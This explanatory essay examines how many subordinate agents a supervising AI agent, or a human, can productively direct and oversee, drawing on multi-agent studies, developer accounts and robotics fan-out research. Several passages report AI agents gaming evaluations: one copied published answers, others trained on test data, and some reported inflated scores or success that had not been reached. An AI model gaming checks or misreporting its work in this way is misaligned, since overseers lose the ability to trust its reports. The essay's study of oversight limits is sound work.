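The financial questions were easy to divide. One subordinate could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could work out how the merger would affect the company's operations. The supervising agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and often ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

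The planning task was to make an object in the game Minecraft, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent took three turns to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A supervised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent had useful work, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

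Averaged over all six tasks, the teams performed about as well as the single agents, with a mean change of −0.3%, but needed many more turns.

| Structure | Average turns | Extra turns | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Supervised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
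| Supervised with peer messages | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to the average number of turns, T, for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents because the exponent is greater than one. Doubling the team roughly triples the turns. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten.

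Those turns share a fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent taking 7.2 turns had about 670 tokens for each. A team taking 24 turns has about 200 per turn, and one taking 157 turns would have about 30, or roughly one sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little capacity left to reason well.

This limit holds only for a fixed budget. A lieutenant who receives another squad gets nine more people who can think for themselves. A developer can likewise pay for each agent's reasoning separately instead of dividing a fixed amount among them. The limit therefore doesn't show that a supervising agent would lose track of a fifth subordinate.

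Even for a fixed budget, there is little evidence for the exact number. The main experiments used teams of at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. Three agents took 11.4 turns when working independently and 26.1 when debating, so structure mattered at least as much as the number of agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five when a supervising agent was in charge. One of the study's models therefore had a productive span above four.

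When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding others usually helped little or made results worse, though peer debate on office work was a small exception. Of the researchers' findings, this one held up best in their statistical checks. Three newer models fit the same pattern on web research. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. As models improve, single agents will probably pass this threshold on more tasks, so a productive span measured on one generation of models may not last.

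### What the error amplification figures mean

According to the last column of the table, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and a supervising agent kept this to 4.4. These figures are less direct evidence for putting an agent in charge than they appear, because they estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, and not how many more wrong answers they gave. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks, they put the factor for teams at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

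The error amplification figures also did not predict performance well. In the researchers' statistical model, which controlled for the number of tools, overhead, the language model's ability and other factors, error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658, where the usual threshold is below 0.05). It had a modest effect only in combination with the single agent's success rate. The table supports this, because peer debate amplified errors almost twice as much as supervision did but still completed slightly more tasks.

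That null result is not strong evidence against supervision either. Each structure was given a single amplification figure for all six kinds of task, so the effect of amplification is hard to separate from the structures' other differences. The statistical model also explained only about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. For the three newer AI models, it predicted that the supervised team with peer messages would do best, but another kind of team did better in all three cases.

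### Supervising agents that benefit from more subordinates

Xu and colleagues obtained very different results with up to ten subordinates. Their task was to fill in large tables from many sources, for example by finding the same few facts about dozens of companies. Subordinates can usually work on separate rows independently, so the task suits a large team. Each subordinate also had its own budget of up to 20 turns, so a larger team could do more work.

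Xu and colleagues first tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, in every role without special training. Its scores improved as the first subordinates joined, then fell when the number reached ten. They think that conflicting answers overwhelmed the supervising agent. They then trained the model on thousands of tasks in which it played both the supervising agent and the subordinates, and rewarded the whole team for the accuracy of the final table. The trained model's scores kept rising up to ten subordinates, the most they tested, so its productive span on this task was at least ten.

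During training, a supervising agent could learn to keep adding subordinates even though the answers did not improve, a familiar problem in management. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the training signal over the agents in each team, so that large teams would not dominate what the model learned.

The improvement came from both better leadership and better subordinates. When the researchers used the trained model only as the supervising agent or only for the subordinates, the accuracy of individual table entries rose by similar amounts. Using it for both worked best. A supervising agent can apparently direct more subordinates when they write better reports, just as officers in the Army's interviews found command easier with skilled subordinates.

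Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the supervising agent's ability matters more than the subordinates'. In the teams that Żywot and colleagues tested, letting the supervising agent reason before acting made a large difference, and the size of the subordinates then hardly mattered. With an 8-billion-parameter supervising agent, the team scored 23.0% on GAIA with tiny subordinates and 23.6% with ones almost twenty times as large. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, by contrast, teams with a weak supervising agent and strong subordinates beat the reverse arrangement for all three companies' models, though only by two to five points.

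The difference may come from what the subordinates did. Those in the first experiment mostly handled a single search, calculation or file at a time, so the supervising agent did nearly all the thinking. Those in the second investigated questions over several rounds. If this is right, a supervising agent can leave more of the thinking to capable subordinates, and perhaps direct more of them, as long as it can trust their reports.

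### Adding workers or adding time

A team with more computing power available can add workers or let the existing ones work longer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared these options on 30 machine-learning competitions. They ran one, two, four or eight workers, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), for up to 72 hours. They scored each team by the percentile its result would have reached among the human competitors.

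| Workers | Score after 24 hours | Score after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four workers did much better than one, but eight did no better than four, within a margin of error of about three and a half points. On this evidence alone, one supervising agent could productively direct about four workers.

The researchers also fitted a curve to all their results and used it to calculate the best number of workers, N, for a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. With the values they fitted, the formula comes to

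N ≈ √(0.54 × C).

A budget of 24 GPU-hours is best spent on four workers for six hours each, and 96 GPU-hours on seven workers for almost 14 hours each. The best number of workers grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the budget multiplies that number by only 1.4, and the rest of the increase goes into running each worker longer.

The curve cannot show when adding a worker would do harm, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula in which more workers always help if the time stays the same. The formula has no term for the overhead of coordinating workers. For large enough budgets, it gives a best number of workers above the eight the researchers tested, but that number is only a guess.

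Coordination took little work in this system because the supervisor was a ranking rule. The rule sorted the team's solutions by score, usually picked one near the top, and gave it to the next free worker to improve. Sometimes it picked two for the worker to combine. It did not read reports or settle disagreements, so a ninth worker would have required almost no extra coordination.

This probably explains why the system used a fixed budget so differently from the teams in the study by Kim and colleagues. Its eight workers used their budget for experiments instead of for talking to each other. Eight workers running for three hours scored 59.9, compared with 56.8 for one worker running for 24 hours, and their advantage at equal cost grew to 7.5 points with larger budgets. But they did need to share results. When the researchers had eight workers start from scratch each time, without seeing the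 team's earlier solutions, they scored only 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly more than one worker.

The ranking rule depended on reliable scores, which came from a separate program that tested each solution on data whose answers the workers had not seen. When the researchers let workers report their own scores instead, the 24-hour result fell from 71.8 to 56.8, the same result a single worker achieved with the independent test. Unreliable reports therefore cancelled out the benefit of seven additional workers.

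### Larger context windows and missing handovers

A larger context window lets a supervising agent hold more reports, but it also reduces the need for a team. In the *OrchBench* simulations, teams' quality advantage over a single agent was 43% smaller with windows of 32,000 tokens than with windows of 16,000, and 80% smaller with windows of 64,000. At 128,000 tokens, a single agent produced better results than a team on jobs with 10, 20 or 50 subtasks. Teams still saved time in some cases, but they were no longer needed to hold all the information.

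The supervising agents in *OrchBench* had to plan everything in advance. They received a job already divided into subtasks, assigned each subtask to an agent, and specified which results each agent should pass to which others. Claude Opus 4.8 did this well with up to 500 subtasks and a maximum of 100 agents, and its plans included 98.1% of the necessary handovers. With 1,000 subtasks, that share fell to 44.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still included all the necessary handovers with 1,000 subtasks, so a larger job doesn't inevitably cause this drop.

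For jobs with 100 subtasks, the quality of the result had almost no relationship to the number of agents in the plan, but it was clearly related to the share of handovers that the plan included. *OrchBench* concludes that preserving information is more important than adding agents. This is sensible, but the simulator partly guarantees it by halving the quality of any result that the plan forgets to pass on. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost no handovers in jobs of 20 or 100 subtasks, yet its average quality fell from 0.910 on the smaller jobs, with about 12 agents, to 0.690 on the larger ones, with about 63. The larger jobs also had more places where compression could lose information, so the number of agents may not have caused the drop.

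The simulated scores also correlated well (0.816, where 1 is a perfect match) with the quality of real work by agents in Claude Code. But this comparison covered only six planning models, and removing one of them lowers the correlation to 0.421. The simulator is reasonable for finding bad plans cheaply, but it can't establish how many agents a supervising agent can direct.

These results come from newer models than the others, including GPT-5.5 and the Claude and Gemini versions already mentioned. They show that a 2026 model can write a plan for 60 or more agents at once. A lieutenant could also write down tasks for 60 people. The simulation ends before the difficult part, which starts when the reports come in and some of them are wrong.

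### What the experiments show about oversight

The tests with up to nine or ten agents, the comparison of one to eight research workers and the simulations all measured productive span, because they tested whether a larger team produced a better result. The briefing experiment measured neither productive span nor oversight. Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring oversight, by counting agents' errors. A single agent forgot facts it had established earlier at rates between 15.8% and 25.2%. The rate was 24.1% for three independent agents, but fell to 8.3% with a supervising agent. Contradictions were also less common with a supervisor, at 9.1% compared with 16.8% for independent agents.

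A supervising agent that reads its subordinates' work can therefore catch errors. But each supervised team in this comparison had three subordinates, so the figures don't show whether the rate of forgotten facts would stay near 8% with six subordinates or rise back to 24%. Teams with a supervising agent also introduced new errors, such as misunderstood messages, at a rate of 1.8%.

The team that kept improving up to ten subordinates shows that the two limits could be far apart. At ten, the trained model scored 40.0% for individual table entries, compared with 28.1% for a trained single agent. Its productive span was therefore at least ten, but it got the whole table right only 0.4% of the time, and the other tables contained errors or gaps. We can't tell how many of those errors the supervising agent could have caught, because the researchers did not record whether it had seen any evidence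 of them.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the research system with eight workers on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read all the code by hand and found problems with five of the 11. On a set of financial questions, a worker had earned a perfect score by downloading the published answers and looking them up in a table. In the others, workers had trained models on test data, used models whose training data probably included the test, or started from models trained on nearly the same task.

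The ranking rule used only the scores, so it could not detect any of this. It would have missed the copied answers whether there was one worker or eight. Its oversight span for this kind of error was therefore zero, although the team's productive span was about four. Only the people who read the code found the problem, after the work was over.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the oversight span. Researchers could plant known errors in the work of some subordinates, such as a program that stores local time, and give the supervising agent teams of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They would need to keep the difficulty of each subordinate's work and the length of its reports constant. They could then count how many planted errors the supervising agent corrected before delivering the result, and how often it "corrected" work that was already right. Repeating the test with shorter reports would show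 how much worse the supervising agent does when reports from 32 subordinates have to fit in the space that four had before.

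## Adding team leaders between the supervisor and the workers

An army enlarges a unit by adding leaders along with the soldiers, so nobody has to direct more people than before. That way, an American lieutenant can command 38 people in a platoon where nobody directs more than six. A supervising agent with too many reports to read could likewise put team leaders between itself and the workers. Some developers build large agent teams this way. Others put hundreds of agents under one supervisor, or use no supervisor, and rely on tests for much of what a team leader would do.

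### What each layer adds and loses

If every leader directs four subordinates, two layers of leaders reach 16 workers (4 × 4) and three layers reach 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Six layers reach 4,096, so a team of 10,000 workers needs seven. If every leader directs ten subordinates, the same team needs only four layers.

| Span of control | Layers of leaders | Workers | Leaders | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
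| 4 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 21 | 86% |
| 4 | 7 | 10,000 | about 3,300 | 70% |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,111 | 81% |

The last column assumes that each layer preserves 95% of what matters in a message, an invented figure used to show how small losses add up. If an order goes down through seven layers and the report comes back up through them, 49% survives the round trip, compared with 66% for four layers. Narrow spans give each leader less to read, but they require more layers, and information can be lost at each one.

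Software can copy the owner's original request word for word to all 10,000 workers, which avoids much of the loss as instructions pass down. Armies do something similar when they expect soldiers to know the intent of the commander two levels up. Reports are harder because the top supervisor couldn't read 10,000 of them. If each leader has a span of four and condenses four reports into one that is as long as each of them, the top supervisor reads four reports that summarize the work of 10,000 agents.

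*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a single layer can reduce the quality of answers. The experiment used questions that required combining facts from several financial reports or academic papers. A model that read all the documents itself scored 68.0 out of 100. When a coordinator sent one subordinate to each document and another step combined their findings, the score was 58.1, about 85% as high, at 38% of the cost. Reporting was not the only cause of the loss, because the subordinates also ran on a weaker model and searched for relevant passages instead of reading everything.

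The system could also have merged reports in batches and then merged the results, but all the findings fit into one batch, so it never needed the extra layers. Akay and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated merging amplified hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. An extra layer can therefore add false information as well as lose true information. Their design tries to prevent this by using relevant source material at each merge as well as the previous summary.

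### One group or several teams

Sixteen agents in one group form 120 pairs, any of which might need to coordinate. Four teams of four contain only 24 pairs, and their leaders form another six. This division saves effort only if most of the other 96 pairs rarely need to coordinate. Suppose the owner of the online shop with the wrong delivery dates puts the database agent and the email agent in different teams. A question about time zones then has to pass through both team leaders instead of going directly from one agent to the other. The owner would do better to put agents that share a problem in the same team.

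*Inside an Agent Team* traced messages and file changes in 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents. It found that the number of direct messages grew almost with the square of team size, and many of these messages came from an early round of introductions. The growth leveled off in the largest teams, where agents began to send messages to everyone at once. Agents working from a shared specification communicated with many of their teammates, while those handing work from one stage to the next communicated mostly with agents at neighboring stages. Naming one agent the coordinator did not make communication flow through it or reliably improve results. Naming a leader probably makes a difference only if that agent has some control over tasks or information.

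In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) organized the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams, on tasks they call ProgramLab. The better structure depended on the task and gained up to 13 points. Since the number of agents stayed the same, extra workers can't explain the difference. The result fits contingency theory, the view in management research that the best structure for an organization depends on its work. It is weaker evidence that team leaders help, because dividing agents into teams changes who works with whom even if nobody is in charge.

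Some tasks give a team leader little to organize. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, found that flat teams tended to do better than hierarchical ones on four sets of questions testing common sense, social reasoning and the recognition of veiled hate speech. One agent can answer each of these short questions alone, so a hierarchy adds handovers without making the work much easier to divide.

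### How developers organize large teams

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described its large agent teams in detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also published accounts of theirs, but only Cursor's teams clearly have several layers.

| Team | Layers of leaders | Direct span | Main check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's planners and workers | Varies with the task | Not stated | Compiler, tests and reviewing agents |
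| Anthropic's research system | One | 3 to 5 | Separate check of citations |
| Anthropic's compiler project | None | No leader, 16 agents | Test suites and an existing compiler |
| Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm | One | Up to 300 | Fact-checking agents, if the supervisor creates them |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group | Not stated | Not stated, about 10,000 agents | Proof checker |

Cursor first ran its coding agents without leaders. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how 20 agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. They spent most of their time waiting and got about as much done as two or three agents. They also made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

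Cursor then tried a fixed plan with a lead agent, which was too rigid. Next it tried a single lead agent that did almost everything. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, this agent's jobs included planning, research, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing and editing code, and deciding when the work was finished. The agent started pausing at random, doing the work itself and reporting success too early. The leader of the ten-man squad in the Army's 1961 trial had a similar problem when he had to run half the squad in person.

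In the design that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole task and writes no code. It can hand large parts of the task to subplanners, which can create more subplanners. Workers take individual tasks, each using a separate copy of the code, and send the planner that requested the work one report covering results, concerns and departures from the plan. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents. The system ran for a week without intervention while building a web browser.

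The structure looks like a platoon, but a planner has much less contact with its subordinates than a squad leader does. It has no information about who is working on a task or whether anyone has started. Lin also found that telling the model to create "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious plans. A planner that follows the numerical instruction may have to handle far more reports than a lieutenant gets from four squads, so adding layers doesn't guarantee a narrow span.

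Layers don't prevent leaders from getting in each other's way either. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares this system with a newer one on a harder task, writing a version of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both systems had planners and workers, the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%.

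When both systems ran with the model Grok 4.5, the planners in the old one had no information about each other and built the same parts in different ways. The program ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries. Agents in the old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as in the new system, but much of this work seems to have been wasted. Their changes conflicted more than 70,000 times before Cursor stopped the run, compared with fewer than a thousand times in four hours under the new system.

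Cursor made several improvements at once, so the comparison does not show how much each one helped. The new planners had to make design decisions themselves and make sure that no two branches of the team decided the same question. Agents also recorded decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts between changes.

Cursor also found that the planner needed a strong model more than the workers did. With Claude Opus 4.8 planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, the SQLite project cost $1,339. When GPT-5.5 did both, the project cost $10,565 and the quality was similar.

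Anthropic's 2025 research system is much smaller. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a lead agent creates three to five subordinates that search in parallel, then combines their findings, and a separate step checks the citations. In passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says each subordinate explores part of the question in its own context window and passes on only the most important material. The system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from doing more work.

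Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a later kind of team, in which workers stay active between tasks and take new ones from a shared queue. Unlike subordinates created for a single task, they gain experience with their part of the project. A single coordinator still oversees them all. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for long, independent tasks, because workers cannot easily share discoveries and may make incompatible changes without noticing.

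Moonshot AI instead chose a very wide span. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes a supervising agent with up to 100 subordinates, and *Agent Swarm* raises the maximum to 300. Neither describes any team leaders. In one example, a user wants the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the supervising agent creates a subordinate for each niche. The subordinates hardly need one another, so this is about the easiest kind of work to supervise. Even so, 300 reports of 500 tokens each would take up 150,000 tokens in a single round.

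The figure of 300 is the maximum number of agents the system can run, and it does not show how many the supervising agent can oversee. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the figure of 100 comes from a technical report and the figure of 300 from product material, which it considers somewhat weaker evidence. Moonshot AI trained only the supervising agent, using a measure that distinguishes real parallel progress from activity that merely looks parallel, so the agent gained nothing by creating subordinates just to keep them busy.

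The largest team in these accounts, a group of OpenAI agents, proved in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that this group had about 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours. OpenAI had divided its agents into groups of different sizes and let the agents in each group communicate with one another. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down, and others that they can.

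OpenAI's researchers and its coding agent, Codex, did some of a leader's work from outside the group. The researchers moved agents over from other problems when this one began to look promising. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and include them in new instructions. OpenAI does not say whether any agents in the group led others.

The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about 270 each. A group of that size has about 50 million pairs, so around 95% would never have exchanged a direct message even if every message had gone to a different pair. One message may have reached many agents, but the group clearly did not work like a squad whose members all talk to each other. We can therefore infer very little about anyone's span of control from the number 10,000.

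OpenAI published the instructions it used for another proof. It told one model to delegate its work to as many as 64 agents in parallel, according to Scientific American.

### When tests and shared lists can replace a leader

A team leader divides work, assigns it, checks it and combines the results. A team may not need a leader if tools can do each of these jobs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes trying this at Anthropic with 16 agents. He asked them to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run, and gave them no supervising agent.

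Each agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software for sharing code made the second one choose another. After finishing its task, an agent merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the file. The agents used hundreds of separate tests to find the remaining problems, so each could pick a different one. After two weeks and nearly $20,000, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

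Cursor's 20 equal agents had also used locks, but they all depended on one file, and agents often waited for it or forgot to release their lock. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task and could move on if another agent had taken a task. They could also run tests to check whether they were making progress. These differences probably explain much of why Carlini's flat team worked and Cursor's did not, though the projects and models also differed.

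Carlini's agents got stuck when they moved from separate tests to building the core of Linux. This was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files, chosen at random, while the new compiler built the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files that the new compiler had built. Different agents could then search different files for different errors. A supervising agent might also have found a way to divide the task, but Carlini did not need one because he had a reliable compiler for comparison.

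A proof checker can replace even more of a leader's judgment. After OpenAI's agents found their proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into the language Lean and checking it, so a program could verify every step. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the agents' 2.7 million messages would need 7,500 hours. Lean makes reading them unnecessary, because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how many bad ideas came before it. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, and the checker can't identify which ideas are worth pursuing.

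Ordinary tests check much less. With Claude Fable 5 planning, both of Cursor's systems eventually passed every SQLite test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one needed 9,908. The tests could not detect this difference, which would matter a great deal to anyone maintaining the program. Carlini had a similar worry about his project, and warns that passing tests can make a project look finished when it usually isn't.

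An automatic check can also slow a large team down. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could stop all the agents, and many of them would try to fix it at the same time. An agent that had to approve and combine everybody's changes also became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. The developers accepted a small, steady rate of errors during the work and cleaned up before release. The online shop could do the same while its agents repaired a copy of the website, but it would have to fix all the errors before customers saw the new delivery dates.

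### When a worker or a team leader goes wrong

In a team with three layers of leaders, including the supervisor, where each leader oversees four others, a faulty worker may spoil only its own part. A faulty team leader just above the workers can spoil the work of four workers, a leader one layer higher can affect 16, and the supervisor can affect all 64.

Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake that nobody catches. Each piece of work depends on the worker and the three leaders above it, so about 4% of the results would be wrong. If all 64 workers reported directly to one supervisor, about 2% would be wrong. The two extra layers are worth having only if their leaders catch more mistakes than they introduce. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and stay within one part of the team.

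Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that one agent's error can spread through a team and grow as other agents build on it. Agents may also agree with each other instead of judging the evidence for themselves. A team leader can stop an error from spreading, but a leader that accepts the error may make it more convincing by including it in a tidy summary of four workers' reports.

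There are few measurements of how layered teams cope with a faulty team leader, so most of the evidence comes from accounts of what went wrong during development. Cursor's overloaded lead agent stopped running workers and refused to create more than a few tasks. Capable workers could not make up for this because they depended on the lead agent for their work. In the later SQLite runs, planners whose individual plans were reasonable could still damage the project by building the same thing twice. Replacing a single planner would not have fixed this because the fault was in how the planners divided the work.

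In a platoon, soldiers can go to the platoon sergeant if their squad leader won't listen. Workers in Cursor's earlier design could report concerns only to the planner that had assigned the task, which made it hard to report a faulty planner. The newer system gives them some ways around the planner. A worker can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks further changes to it until an outside agent has split it up. An agent can also change an important part of the program outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. If the change breaks something elsewhere, the agents working there get an error that leads them to the comment.

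Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer. Some saw everything a worker had done, some saw only the result, and others saw only the program as a whole. Lin reports that no single kind caught everything, but they worked well together. A reviewer that looks at the program itself does not depend on the planner's account of it, so it is more likely to notice when the planner is wrong.

A coordinator that stops completely is easier to notice but can do just as much harm. Anthropic points out that the whole team halts when its coordinator fails, whereas agents that work through a shared store of information can continue if any one of them stops. But these agents may duplicate each other's work or keep responding to each other's findings without getting anywhere, so somebody has to decide in advance when the team should stop.

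*ArcticSwarm* (2026) presents a research system that keeps a supervising agent but limits what it can do. The supervising agent cannot send its report until the other agents have finished or a waiting period has run out, and idle agents review the others' work. After the report, an audit checks whether the claims are supported. If at least two claims are unverified, any claim is contradicted, or the team considered only one possible answer, the program takes away the supervising agent's ability to report and makes it continue working. The supervising agent therefore can't overrule the check to finish early, though a wrong answer may still pass if the audit makes the same mistake.

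## How many agents one person can oversee

A person usually answers for an agent team's work, no matter how many team leaders and tests the team has. Microsoft researchers interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents, and the most common number to run at once was three. Research on people who operate several robots helps explain why this number is so low. It is less useful for estimating how many agents a person can check properly, because someone can keep a large team busy without noticing its mistakes.

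### Fan-out

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began to estimate how many robots one operator could run, a number they called fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, treat robots as leverage for a person's attention. The estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The formula is

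fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose each agent at the online shop with the wrong delivery dates can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of the owner's attention. While the first agent works alone, the owner has time to deal with four others, so the owner can run 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents, counting the first. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention, the owner can run only 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.

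Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula for identical, independent robots. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot can work alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If an owner attends to agents in turn, an agent that gets stuck after eight minutes could therefore share the owner with only one agent that needs five minutes of attention at a time, because two would take ten minutes.

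The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. As Crandall and colleagues point out, a lower standard allows a longer neglect time. An owner who tolerates more mistakes therefore has a higher fan-out, although neither the agents nor the owner has improved. Shorter visits also raise fan-out. If the owner spends two and a half minutes on each agent instead of five, fan-out rises from five to nine, whether the visits are shorter because the reports are clearer or because the owner has stopped reading them.

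Neglect time is also harder to measure for a language-model agent than for a robot. A robot stuck in a ditch stops moving, but an agent that has assumed the wrong time zone keeps working and reports success. Its owner may then count 20 minutes of good unattended work when the work went wrong after three. A fan-out based on how often agents ask for help is therefore closer to the productive span than to the oversight span.

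### Queues, task switching and simultaneous alarms

The shop owner could oversee five agents only if they needed help in perfect rotation, and even then would be busy every minute. The investor's blog post *how many agents can you manage* describes tasks that take from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and the investor can barely manage four agents. When task times vary that much, sometimes two agents will need attention at once and sometimes none will.

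Engineers have a standard formula for a similar problem, where several machines share one repairer. The table applies this formula to the shop, assuming that actual times vary randomly around averages of 20 minutes of unattended work and five minutes of attention.

| Agents | Share of time the owner is busy | Average wait for attention | Visits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 6.6 |
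| 4 | 69% | 4 minutes | 8.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 9.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 11.6 |

With five agents, the owner is free a fifth of the time, but an agent that needs help waits six minutes on average. Going from five agents to eight adds only two visits an hour but more than doubles the wait.

People also seem to do the job worse when they are busy nearly all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the shop owner should oversee at most four agents. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which several operators shared robots, suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

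Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If an agent waits five minutes on average before the owner attends to it, the shop's fan-out falls from five to 20 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1 = 3. Agents wait partly because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so the others queue, and partly because operators can take seconds to minutes to notice a problem. Operators can miss problems when they have too much work, or when they have too little and get bored or complacent.

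When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in their predictions for simulated drones, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. Unnoticed problems caused more of the delay than queues did. In a highly automated system that used management by exception, where the automation acts unless the operator steps in, there should be almost no queues, but the predicted number still fell by 36% because operators did not always notice when they were needed.

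Switching between agents takes time too. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what it has been doing. If the shop owner needs two minutes to remember each agent's task, a visit takes seven minutes and fan-out drops below four. The essay *Your parallel Agent limit* describes another burden on people who use coding agents. Its author keeps track of how far to trust each session, and after losing track of one has to reread everything it produced.

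The table also assumes that agents get stuck independently. If the shop's test database goes down, all five agents will stop at about the same time, and an owner who deals with them one by one will reach the last after 20 minutes. An owner who recognizes the common cause can restart the database once. But to recognize it, the owner has to look at the team as a whole while five separate alarms are going off.

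*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, finds the older fan-out models too optimistic. It argues that they confuse a robot's abilities with its operator's behavior. A trusting operator may leave the same robot alone for much longer than a cautious one, and under the old formula that difference would count as a difference in the robot. It also argues that these models cover only one person interacting with one robot at a time, so they do not suit a person who gives one instruction to a whole group.

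### What the operators of drones and robots controlled

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator could control one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The ranges are wide partly because the operators had very different jobs. Someone flying an aircraft by hand has little attention left for a second one, while someone who only changes the plans of self-flying aircraft can handle several.

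Their own simulation was of the second kind. The operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defenses, and each drone started with a planned route and targets. The drones flew themselves. The operator watched their progress, changed a route if a new threat appeared, and gave the commands to arm and fire weapons. An operator who was overloaded or had a drone running late could ask for more time at a target, and early requests were more likely to succeed.

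Operators always had four drones, so the reductions of 67% and 36% are changes in a calculated limit, not an observed one. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as giving an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not a prediction of the actual number.

The American military research agency DARPA aimed much higher in its OFFSET program (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held its last field trial in 2021. The goal was for small infantry units to use swarms of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots in cities. One person cannot steer that many machines, so the operator chooses a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software works out which robots go where.

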